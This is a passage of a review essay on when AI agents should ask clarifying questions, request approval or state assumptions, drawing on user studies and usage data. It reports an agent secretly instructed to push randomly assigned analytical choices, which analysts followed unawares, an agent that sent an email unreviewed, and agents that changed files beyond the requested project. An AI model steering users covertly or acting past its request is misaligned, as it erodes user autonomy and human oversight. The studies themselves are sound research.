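Showing alternatives may not achieve much if the assistant also argues for one of them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how strongly an agent's preferences influence professional analysts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the trial by saying that people usually assume experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

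Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. They had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of these decisions.

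The analyst did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to promote its assigned side but to remain honest, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had been assigned.

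On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. This doesn't mean that the agent changed 86% of the decisions, since people would agree with a coin flip half the time by chance. The agent's support for an option raised the probability that analysts chose it by 72 percentage points. Put simply, about 72% of the decisions went whichever way the coin fell. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option anyway, and that option matched the coin half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points. (This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.)

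When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Users' own reports would therefore be a poor way to tell whether they chose freely from a list of options.

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference between expanding and discontinuing the programme, which shifted the analysts' final recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion mainly through the smaller choices that lead to it.

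The trial suggests that a system learns little about what a user wants when the user accepts its recommendation. Suppose an assistant offers two options, users are evenly divided between them, and its recommendation is as influential as the agent's was in the trial. Out of every 100 users, 86 will take the recommended option, but only 50 of them prefer it. A user's acceptance therefore raises the probability that they prefer that option only from 50% to about 58%. A rejection reveals much more about what the user wants.

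This matters less when the user has no preference. Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself, and many analysts probably had no opinion when the agent gave its recommendation. If someone doesn't care which of two similar flights they take, a recommendation saves them time. It becomes a problem when the choice affects something the user cares about but hasn't connected with the options, such as when the statistical method determines whether farmers keep a programme.

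One possible remedy is for the assistant to ask what the user thinks before it recommends anything. In 77% of the decisions in the trial, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. But KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Many of the analysts' positions may have been tentative, but asking first still offers limited protection if the assistant then argues for something else.

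As another remedy, the researchers propose that the agent make the best case for every option. The agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other side, and in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A balanced list might influence analysts much less than the agent's one-sided advice did, but the trial didn't test this.

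The size of the effect may also be specific to this setting. The agent was instructed to favour a side, there was only one task, and the data were synthetic. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either. An agent without an assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. It may argue less insistently for its choices, but it would push every user in the same direction, whereas the coin flips varied the direction.

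Every analyst in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues worked with an agent that favored one option, so the trial shows how strongly a recommendation can influence a choice. It didn't compare an agent that asked with one that proceeded, so it doesn't show whether the agent should have offered the choice at all.

### A missing comparison

None of these studies compared a clarifying question, a stated assumption and a set of options on the same task. *Resilient Chatbots* compared the widest range of responses, but its participants judged scenarios in which a chatbot had already failed. The Aporia study came closest to testing questions against stated assumptions in actual work, but its two tools also differed in how they displayed decisions and whether they wrote tests for them.

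A direct test would need to keep the missing information the same and change only how the assistant handles it. Participants could state the relevant preferences a week earlier, among many unrelated ones, so that researchers would know when an assumption was wrong without reminding participants of their preferences. One group would then answer a question about the missing information, another would read a one-line assumption above the result, and a third would choose between results listed in random order. A fourth group could see the same results as the third, but with one marked as recommended, to separate the value of options from the influence of the recommendation.

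The researchers would have to count all the time people spent, including answering questions and making corrections, and check whether the final result matched the earlier preferences. For the group that read an assumption, the most useful figure would be the share of wrong assumptions that people corrected. In the example with a one-minute question, stating the assumption would be the better choice only if that share reached about three quarters.

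## How the stakes of a task change what people want

The cost-benefit rule for asking uses a single figure, L, for the total loss from a wrong result, but someone who calls a task "high-stakes" could mean at least three things.

- The harm could be large. A currency exchange for the wrong amount costs more than an alarm at the wrong hour.
- The harm could be impossible to undo. A clumsy sentence in an email does little damage, but the sender can't take it back.
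- A mistake could waste a lot of work. If an agent picks the wrong dates early in planning a trip, nothing bad has happened yet, but every later booking will be wrong too.

Users have to check early to avoid wasted work, but they can prevent an irreversible mistake by checking just before the action, however much work came before it. A large mistake that is easy to reverse, such as moving too much money between the user's own accounts, may need no check beforehand if the user will notice it afterwards.

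Most of the evidence concerns confirmation requests, not clarifying questions. Some researchers gave people tasks with different stakes, while others only asked people what they would want at different stakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), for example, describes tasks in a questionnaire and asks how risky each one seems and how much of it people would want an AI agent to do. Answers to hypothetical questions like these may overstate how much control people want in practice.

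### Approving plans and actions on riskier tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results when they take part in an agent's work. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time. The study split 248 participants into four groups. One left everything to the agent, one could edit the plan, one had to approve or change each action, and one did both. The tasks ran in a simulation, so participants didn't risk their own money, but they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

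The researchers chose six everyday tasks from ten that nine people had rated for risk in a pilot. They called the five tasks rated riskiest high-risk and the other five low-risk, then took three from each group. As a result, a television repair appointment counted as high-risk and a flight booking as low-risk.

| Correct results in He and colleagues | Agent alone | User approved actions | User edited plan | User did both |
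|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (high risk) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (high risk) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair (high risk) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm (low risk) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (low risk) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip itinerary (low risk) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

All three high-risk tasks started with a faulty plan and all three low-risk tasks with a correct one, so only the high-risk plans needed fixing. This may explain why involvement helped more on the high-risk tasks. Average success on those tasks was 41% when the agent worked alone and 47% when people were fully involved, compared with 66% and 65% on the low-risk tasks.

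The results for individual tasks suggest that user involvement helped when the agent had made a mistake that people could fix. The plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless the user split the step. The plan for the alarm was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. Approving actions helped most with the trip itinerary, a low-risk task, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The experiment can't show whether risk itself made any difference.

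Taking part also didn't help people judge when to trust the agent. Among those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce a correct result, although it never did. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking clear and complete. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

He and colleagues count trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced, which seems too strict for the credit card payment. The agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time on its own, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The currency exchange is better evidence that people trusted a plan they should have rejected.

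People who saw more risk in a task trusted its plan less (a correlation of −0.29). But perceived risk did not correlate with whether people's trust in the final result matched its correctness. Perceiving risk seems to have made people warier in general without helping them find the mistake. Involvement increased people's mental load and lowered their confidence.

These results measure whether involvement works, not whether people want it, because the researchers decided who could be involved. Most people made changes when they could. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one plan, and of the 124 who reviewed actions, 114 changed at least one action.

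### Actions that people cannot take back

How much people want an agent to ask first seems to depend more on what it is about to do than on how important the task is. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send emails. After each of five tasks, they rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

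| Average rating (1–5) in Pochampally and colleagues | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

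Participants cared least about approving the agent's action in the task with the highest stakes. The researchers classed this task as irreversible because a student can't take back a submitted assignment, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could still check it before handing it in. In the email task, the agent took the final step itself by sending the message to another person.

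Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately while keeping the stakes constant. The students also rated the agent less successful at the email than at any other task. All 20 were concerned that it had just sent the message without showing it to them, so the high rating partly reflects annoyance at a specific event.

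One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The student wanted a chance to approve the email because the request might not have specified everything that mattered. A preview shows the user what the agent has assumed while there is still time to change it, so a confirmation request can partly serve the purpose of a clarifying question. This works only if the user reads the preview, and the programmers in the Aporia study approved plans without taking in what they contained.

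Software developers get such requests many times a day because coding agents often need permission to change files or run commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Request or circumstance in Salerno and colleagues | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
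| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| Action doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access | Would never allow | 56.1% |
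| Deleting files | Would never allow | 23.4% |

Far fewer people ruled out deletion than access to sensitive data. This may be partly because backups can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a leaked password or medical record. One interviewee relied on backups and version control, which stores earlier versions of code, to recover from an agent's mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether the user can undo the action and how.

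The answers also suggest that people don't always want more confirmation requests as the stakes rise. They are happy for an agent to read project files with few interruptions, and they want to consider a deletion before it happens. But someone who would never give an agent administrator access has no use for a request to approve it, and would rather the agent didn't try. One interviewee said they would probably change system settings themselves. For the most dangerous actions, a fixed prohibition may therefore suit people better than a request for approval.

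Salerno and colleagues surveyed people about stakes but did not vary them. The survey offered fixed answers, and a person who ticks "never" may make exceptions under pressure. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but this doesn't show what they do after hundreds of such requests, which depends on experience. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action.

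A permission also establishes only what the agent may do, not what the user wants it to do. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Asking "May I edit files in this workspace?" would not have prevented this.

### Mistakes that spoil the work that follows

An early mistake in a long task may do no lasting harm but still take a lot of work to fix, because the agent has to redo everything that depended on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how often an agent should pause so the user can catch such mistakes.

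In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end. One said that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were". But another would "rather do it myself" than check every step.

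Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to pause. It assumes that each step has a known chance of being right and that one mistake makes every later step wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If each kind of action always takes the same time, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

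T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [(m − i) × D + E + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)].

C is the time a check takes, D the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake, E the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, and Pₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. The sum covers every step where that mistake could be. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step k. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule. The model works backwards from the end of the task, calculating the best next check for each possible starting point.

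In an invented example, an agent carries out a task of eight steps and needs 20 seconds to redo each one. A check takes the user 10 seconds, and inspecting one step takes 3. The user will always check the final result, and the designer is considering an extra check after step four. For simplicity, the agent makes no further mistakes once the user has corrected one.

The extra check takes 10 seconds. If the mistake is in the first four steps, the check spares the agent from redoing the last four, which saves 80 seconds, or 70 after subtracting the check. If the mistake is in the last four steps, the user has four fewer steps to inspect, which saves 12 seconds, or 2 after subtracting the check. If there is no mistake, the 10 seconds are wasted.

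When each step has a 90% chance of being right, these outcomes have probabilities of about 34%, 23% and 43%, and the extra check saves an average of 20 seconds. When each step has a 99% chance, the check adds about 6 seconds on average, and the break-even point is about 97%. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on how reliable the agent is, even if a mistake would waste the same amount of work.

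Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the full model on a simulated 16-step task. The model checked nearly every step when the agent was right at most 70% of the time, and only the final result when the agent was right 99% of the time.

In a later test of the model's schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing.

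The timing of the mistake mattered much more. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when it came late. The researchers controlled where the agent went wrong, so this is fairly direct evidence about wasted work.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the check at the end. Most also disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. However, every task in the paired comparison contained a mistake, and participants saw only one task without a mistake. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have been free of mistakes, and extra checks on those would only have taken time. Both the saving and the preference would probably be smaller in ordinary use, and smaller still with a more reliable agent.

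People also don't always want the most checks on the tasks where agents fail most often. One participant wanted frequent checks for an elaborate task like planning a trip, but only a final check when adding groceries to a cart. Agents often failed at the shopping task, so the model scheduled more checks there than people expected. Such checks can save time even when people think the task is too trivial to need them.

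The model counts only time, so it leaves out the other two kinds of stakes. It treats permanently deleting a file the same as cropping a picture if both steps are equally reliable and take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting financial loss and risk, and requiring a check before some high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

The model also assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, but when a request is underspecified, it often isn't. In the first study, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections, and participants had trouble saying whether this was a mistake. The agent might have settled this by asking about price and location before it searched, but more frequent checks would not have.

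### Verification for risky actions and questions for ambiguous requests

Interviews from a study of voice assistants in cars suggest that people see a difference between being asked for missing information and being asked for approval. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 employees of a car company sit in a mock-up car and read requests aloud to an assistant. One request was to drive to a contact who had emailed his address, with a charging stop if the battery would run low. The assistant reported what it was doing as it worked in half of the tasks, and in the rest it said nothing between acknowledging the request and giving the final result.

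The experiment tested progress reports. The researchers made the requests explicit so that the assistant wouldn't need to ask clarifying questions. Participants thought the assistant was much faster when it reported its progress, although it took equally long either way. They also trusted it slightly more and found the experience less frustrating.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how much spoken feedback they wanted and whether the assistant should notify them when it was uncertain or decide for itself. Many wanted detailed feedback at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, though they expected the detail to return when a task was new, ambiguous or important. One participant added that the assistant should "remember my answers and ask fewer questions next time".

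Kirmayr and colleagues report a clear consensus that an assistant should ask a follow-up question when a request is ambiguous, however much the user trusts it. When participants talked about actions with serious consequences, such as contacting people or sending emails, most wanted the assistant to verify what it was about to do. For low-stakes choices, many wanted it to proceed. One participant said of choosing a fast-food stop, "McDonald's, just take the faster one".

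That last example doesn't fit the consensus well. A request for a McDonald's on the way is slightly ambiguous because it doesn't specify which one, but the participant didn't want to be asked. As in a survey, participants may have been picturing only ambiguities that mattered to them, and the assistant had never interrupted them with a question.

The amount of missing information and the size of the stakes can vary independently. A request to pay a named person an exact amount from a particular account may have high stakes but leave nothing to clarify, though the user might still want to see the payment before it goes out. A request to choose between two fast-food restaurants is missing information, but the stakes are low, so the assistant can choose. A request to email a professor about an extension, without saying how long the user needs, is missing information and has high stakes.

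None of these studies gave people the same underspecified request at different stakes and measured whether they wanted a clarifying question. There is much better evidence that people want to approve certain actions, especially irreversible ones that affect others. For the email, the agent may be able to clarify the request and get approval with one interruption. Writing a draft is reversible, so the agent can fill the gaps itself, point out that it has assumed a one-week extension, and wait for approval before sending.

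## How the user's knowledge and experience change what they want

Knowledge of the subject and experience with AI agents can change what people want in different ways, and studies of "experts" don't always specify which kind of expertise their participants had. An accountant using an agent for the first time can answer almost any question about the books but may not know how far to let the agent run. A programmer who works with agents all day has a better sense of that, but may struggle to answer an agent's questions about an unfamiliar tax form.

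Subject knowledge affects q, p and L in the earlier rule for when to ask, q × p × L > c. Someone who knows the subject is more likely to give a usable answer, which raises q. But they also tend to say more in their request, which makes a wrong guess less likely and lowers p, and they notice a bad result sooner, which makes it easier to fix and lowers L. Novices leave more out of their requests and are less able to fill in what's missing, so the people whose requests most need clarifying may also have the most trouble with clarifying questions.

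### Questions that people can't answer yet

In *Beyond expert users*, Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University argue that most assistants and benchmarks assume an expert user, who has a complete set of preferences and can state any of them when asked. Their example of a non-expert is someone buying hiking boots for the first time. The buyer can give a size, a budget and a colour, but may not know that boots come in different widths or that the depth of the ridges on the sole (the lugs) affects where they can safely walk. Asking this buyer about lug depth therefore achieves nothing, and the same lack of knowledge keeps them from telling the right pair from a similar one in a list of recommendations.

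Saracay and colleagues turn this argument into a model called CoPref. It describes the user by a preference state, the set of features they have formed a preference about so far. An expert's state contains every relevant feature from the start, while a non-expert's starts small and grows only when the assistant mentions a feature in a way that helps the user decide. The model borrows three categories from economics that describe what buyers need to judge a product.

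| Kind of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | An example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

A clarifying question therefore works for only one of the three kinds. The model is also simplified in that one suitable message is always enough and users never forget a preference or change their minds.

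The sweater-shopping study tested the idea on 25 people. Each saw questions about ten features and could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, including the 28% who called themselves very familiar with sweaters. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation.

These figures probably overstate how often people learned what they wanted. Even a tentative written preference counted. People may also have asked for examples out of curiosity because the option was on the screen. An explanation can also push people towards a choice, as it did with the professional analysts who followed an agent's randomly assigned recommendations.

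Still, examples could make a question worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose that half of users can answer a question immediately, that examples help 85% of the others, and that the assistant has a 30% chance of a wrong guess that would take five minutes to fix. Only the 85% comes from the study. If asking takes a minute, a plain question isn't worthwhile, because it saves an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75 minutes. With examples, 92.5% of users can answer and the question saves about 1.39 minutes, so it is worth asking if looking at the examples adds less than about 23 seconds.

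An assistant can't easily know in advance which users will need examples or explanations to answer its questions. In the sweater study, gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. The assistant doesn't have to guess if it offers "show me examples" and "explain this" alongside the possible answers, as in the study.

Some questions require no expertise. In Google's health studies, people with no medical training welcomed questions about their symptoms, perhaps because they could answer from what they had noticed. They would have found it much harder to say which diagnosis they suspected. An assistant can often ask novices about their situation, such as where they plan to hike, and work out the technical details itself.

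### Simulated shoppers who have to learn

Saracay and colleagues used their model to build CoShop, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films or books. The agent talks to a simulated user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, and the pick is correct if it matches an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. An agent can fail by leaving out the right item, or by including it without teaching the user enough to recognise it.

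Across the five models tested, the highest success rate in any catalogue was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. The best results for films and books were 46% and 20%. The main difficulty was learning the user's preferences, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to discover them in conversation.

GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with simulated users who could answer any question, but 27.7% of the time with those who needed examples or explanations for some features. Even 57.0% is far below what the models typically achieved with complete information, so GPT-5.2 also failed to find out many things that users could have told it.

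More questions of the same kind would not have solved this. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. No model volunteered technical explanations. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, so giving users more information can help even if the questions don't improve. Newer models may be better at both asking questions and giving information.

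CoShop's main weakness is that a language model plays the users, and the researchers used a real customer's purchases to infer what each user could answer. If the customer chose a feature more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, the simulated user knew about that preference from the start or could state it when asked. Otherwise, the user needed examples or an explanation.

This makes some of the simulated shoppers unrealistic. Saracay and colleagues give price as a typical feature that people can state without help, but only 14% of the simulated clothes shoppers could state a price preference unaided. None could say whether they wanted something waterproof until they had seen an example. On average, a quarter of the relevant features required a technical explanation, but such features were rare in the study with real people. CoShop therefore shows that agents do badly when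 users don't yet know what they want, but it probably overstates how often that happens with clothes.

### Novices and experts with real assistants

Few studies directly compare how novices and experts respond to an assistant's questions. *RecQuest* (2025) examined conversations with a recommender system. Experts mentioned an average of 9.01 specific attributes, compared with 6.80 for novices. Experts also used more technical terms, such as "autofocus", and got slightly better results (40.4% versus 35.9%). Novices more often asked the system for clarification, which fits the argument that novices need explanations but doesn't show how either group feels about being questioned.

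*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) tested product advisors that adapted to people's knowledge, and novices and experts responded differently to the versions. But the researchers scripted the advisor to isolate the effect of how it presented information, which ruled out free conversation, where a novice might struggle with a question or ask what it meant. They also relied on people's own accounts of how much they knew.

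The amount of explanation people want may depend on how much time they have. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), four novices reviewed answers an AI assistant had given them in an earlier test. With no time pressure, they preferred answers that explained more and suited their level. The researchers suspect that novices in a hurry would prefer short answers. If the same is true of the questions an assistant asks, explanations that help novices choose could annoy them when they are short of time.

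Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides much larger but less direct evidence, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task, from novice to expert. The rating was specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, and an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on an accounting script.

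The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with five from a novice. After adjusting for differences such as the type and value of the work, Anthropic found that each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. Much of the original gap therefore reflects other differences between the sessions.

Experts may leave fewer gaps in their instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs their input again. But this result is partly built into the rating, because the model counted precise instructions as one sign of expertise. A long run of actions also doesn't prove that the user was happy for the agent to continue.

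The analysis is more useful for deciding what to ask about. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Questions about the goal therefore probably suit more users than questions about the method. The accountant may be no better able than a novice to answer questions about the method.

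Novices also gave up more readily. When a session ran into trouble, it ended in failure with no code written 19% of the time for novices, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A good question from the AI might have saved some of those sessions, and a question the user couldn't answer might have ended others, but the analysis doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### What experts remember after seeing an attempt

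People who know a subject well don't supply all their knowledge at the start. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to work on 33 unresolved issues in software projects they had contributed to. In 49% of prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of prompts that asked for a correction, the developers added knowledge that the agent couldn't get from the issue description or its surroundings.

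Seeing an attempt seems to have reminded developers what the agent didn't know, much as a general answer prompted the woman with osteoporosis to tell Google's health assistant her age. This supports letting an agent make a small start before it asks anything. Developers who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. However, the developers chose their own approach, and the sample was small.

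Developers who knew the project better were more likely to add their own knowledge when they asked for code. Those who had recently made more than ten contributions to the project did so in 70% of their requests, compared with 48% for the others. Developers who had used Cursor before did so in 81% of theirs, but there were only three of them.

The agent ended 62% of its responses with a suggested next step, and developers replied to only 7% of these suggestions. Most were vague offers to continue rather than clarifying questions, and the ones that got replies were more specific. A general invitation to say more evidently isn't enough to get a reply, even from people with plenty to tell the agent.

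### Fewer approvals and more interruptions with experience

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, ending when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

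Anthropic suggests that new users check each of an agent's actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt it, and that with experience they start to let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users would want fewer confirmation requests but just as much control. We could infer little from this about whether they also want fewer clarifying questions.

The fall in approvals may explain part of the rise in interruptions. A user who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing it, but one who has turned off approvals has to interrupt the agent. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though. If the share of turns without approvals went from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of those turns and only 1% of the others for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more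 human input.

Self-selection could produce the trend in approvals even if no one changed their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users run the agent without approvals and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, then 40% of the remaining users run it without approvals. The share has doubled because most of the people who dislike handing over control have left.

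People who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so these people must have averaged at least about five sessions a day. Checking how often these same people used approvals when they started would show how much their own behaviour changed.

The agent also improved during the same period. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. New customers could reach a high session count only in later months, so some of their apparent trust may be a response to a better agent.

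Even if experience causes people to turn off approvals, usage records don't show why they do it. Someone may trust the agent, be tired of clicking, or be following a colleague's recommendation. Similarly, a user may interrupt the agent because they are annoyed or because they are comfortable redirecting it.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions.

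| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
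| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent stopped to offer options almost three times as often as it stopped to clarify a request. Users who know what they want may still have to choose between technical approaches, which could be difficult if they don't understand the code.

Users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, which suggests that the agent sometimes went ahead when a question would have helped. But users may not have realised what was missing until they saw the agent go wrong, as with the developers who used Cursor. In those cases, a general question at the start might not have brought out the missing information.

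How often Claude asks questions also reflects Anthropic's decision to train it to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. More questions on harder tasks could mean that Claude recognises when it is uncertain, but they don't show that users wanted that many questions.

### What developers say they want

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted an agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

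Developers who said they interrupted agents for misunderstanding them were more likely to want a pause when instructions were ambiguous (66%, compared with 40% of other developers). They may value questions more because they have seen agents guess wrong. Or they may write less complete requests, or tend to select more options in surveys.

Experience with an agent could make people want it to ask either fewer questions or more. Someone who has used an agent for a year has seen it succeed many times, but has also had more chances to see it guess wrong. The survey results don't show which effect is larger.

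Developers' ratings of how independently they let agents work varied more by person than by type of work. Across 11 activities, such as planning and testing, differences between people accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for 2.1%. About 70% remained unexplained, so knowing who the user is still leaves much uncertainty about what they want on a given task. Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk were willing to accept more autonomy.

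Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful with confirmation requests. Among those who had heard of a security incident, privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because the agent was doing something familiar and harmless.

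Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, give the clearest sign that subject knowledge and tool experience shift users' preferences in different directions. They asked 171 users of coding agents whether they would rather divide a task and leave the agent to do its part, or work on it together with continuous attention. For a familiar task that was easy to check, 34% leaned towards working together, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar part of a system or a task with subtle requirements.

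Of the same people, 68% agreed that they handed over more as they gained experience with AI tools. An experienced user may therefore leave an agent alone with familiar code but want to stay closely involved on an unfamiliar project. However, in the second scenario, mistakes would also be hard to see and the developer would have to maintain the result. Either condition could make people want more involvement, even if they knew the code well.

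Users can also be involved without answering questions. In written comments, the form of collaboration that developers described most often was questioning the agent until they understood its work. One developer wanted an agent to present its assumptions and a few important decisions at checkpoints during unfamiliar work, without going through every step together. The same developer complained about agents that "ask questions the repository could answer" (the repository is where a project's code is kept).

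### An assistant trained to ask

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built a coding assistant that decides when to ask questions. One model checks whether a request is clear enough. If it isn't, a second model writes clarifying questions, and the first checks the request again with the user's reply. In one example, the user submits an unfinished function with a note about fetching user data. The assistant asks what data the function should return and what should happen if the fetch fails, then writes the code.

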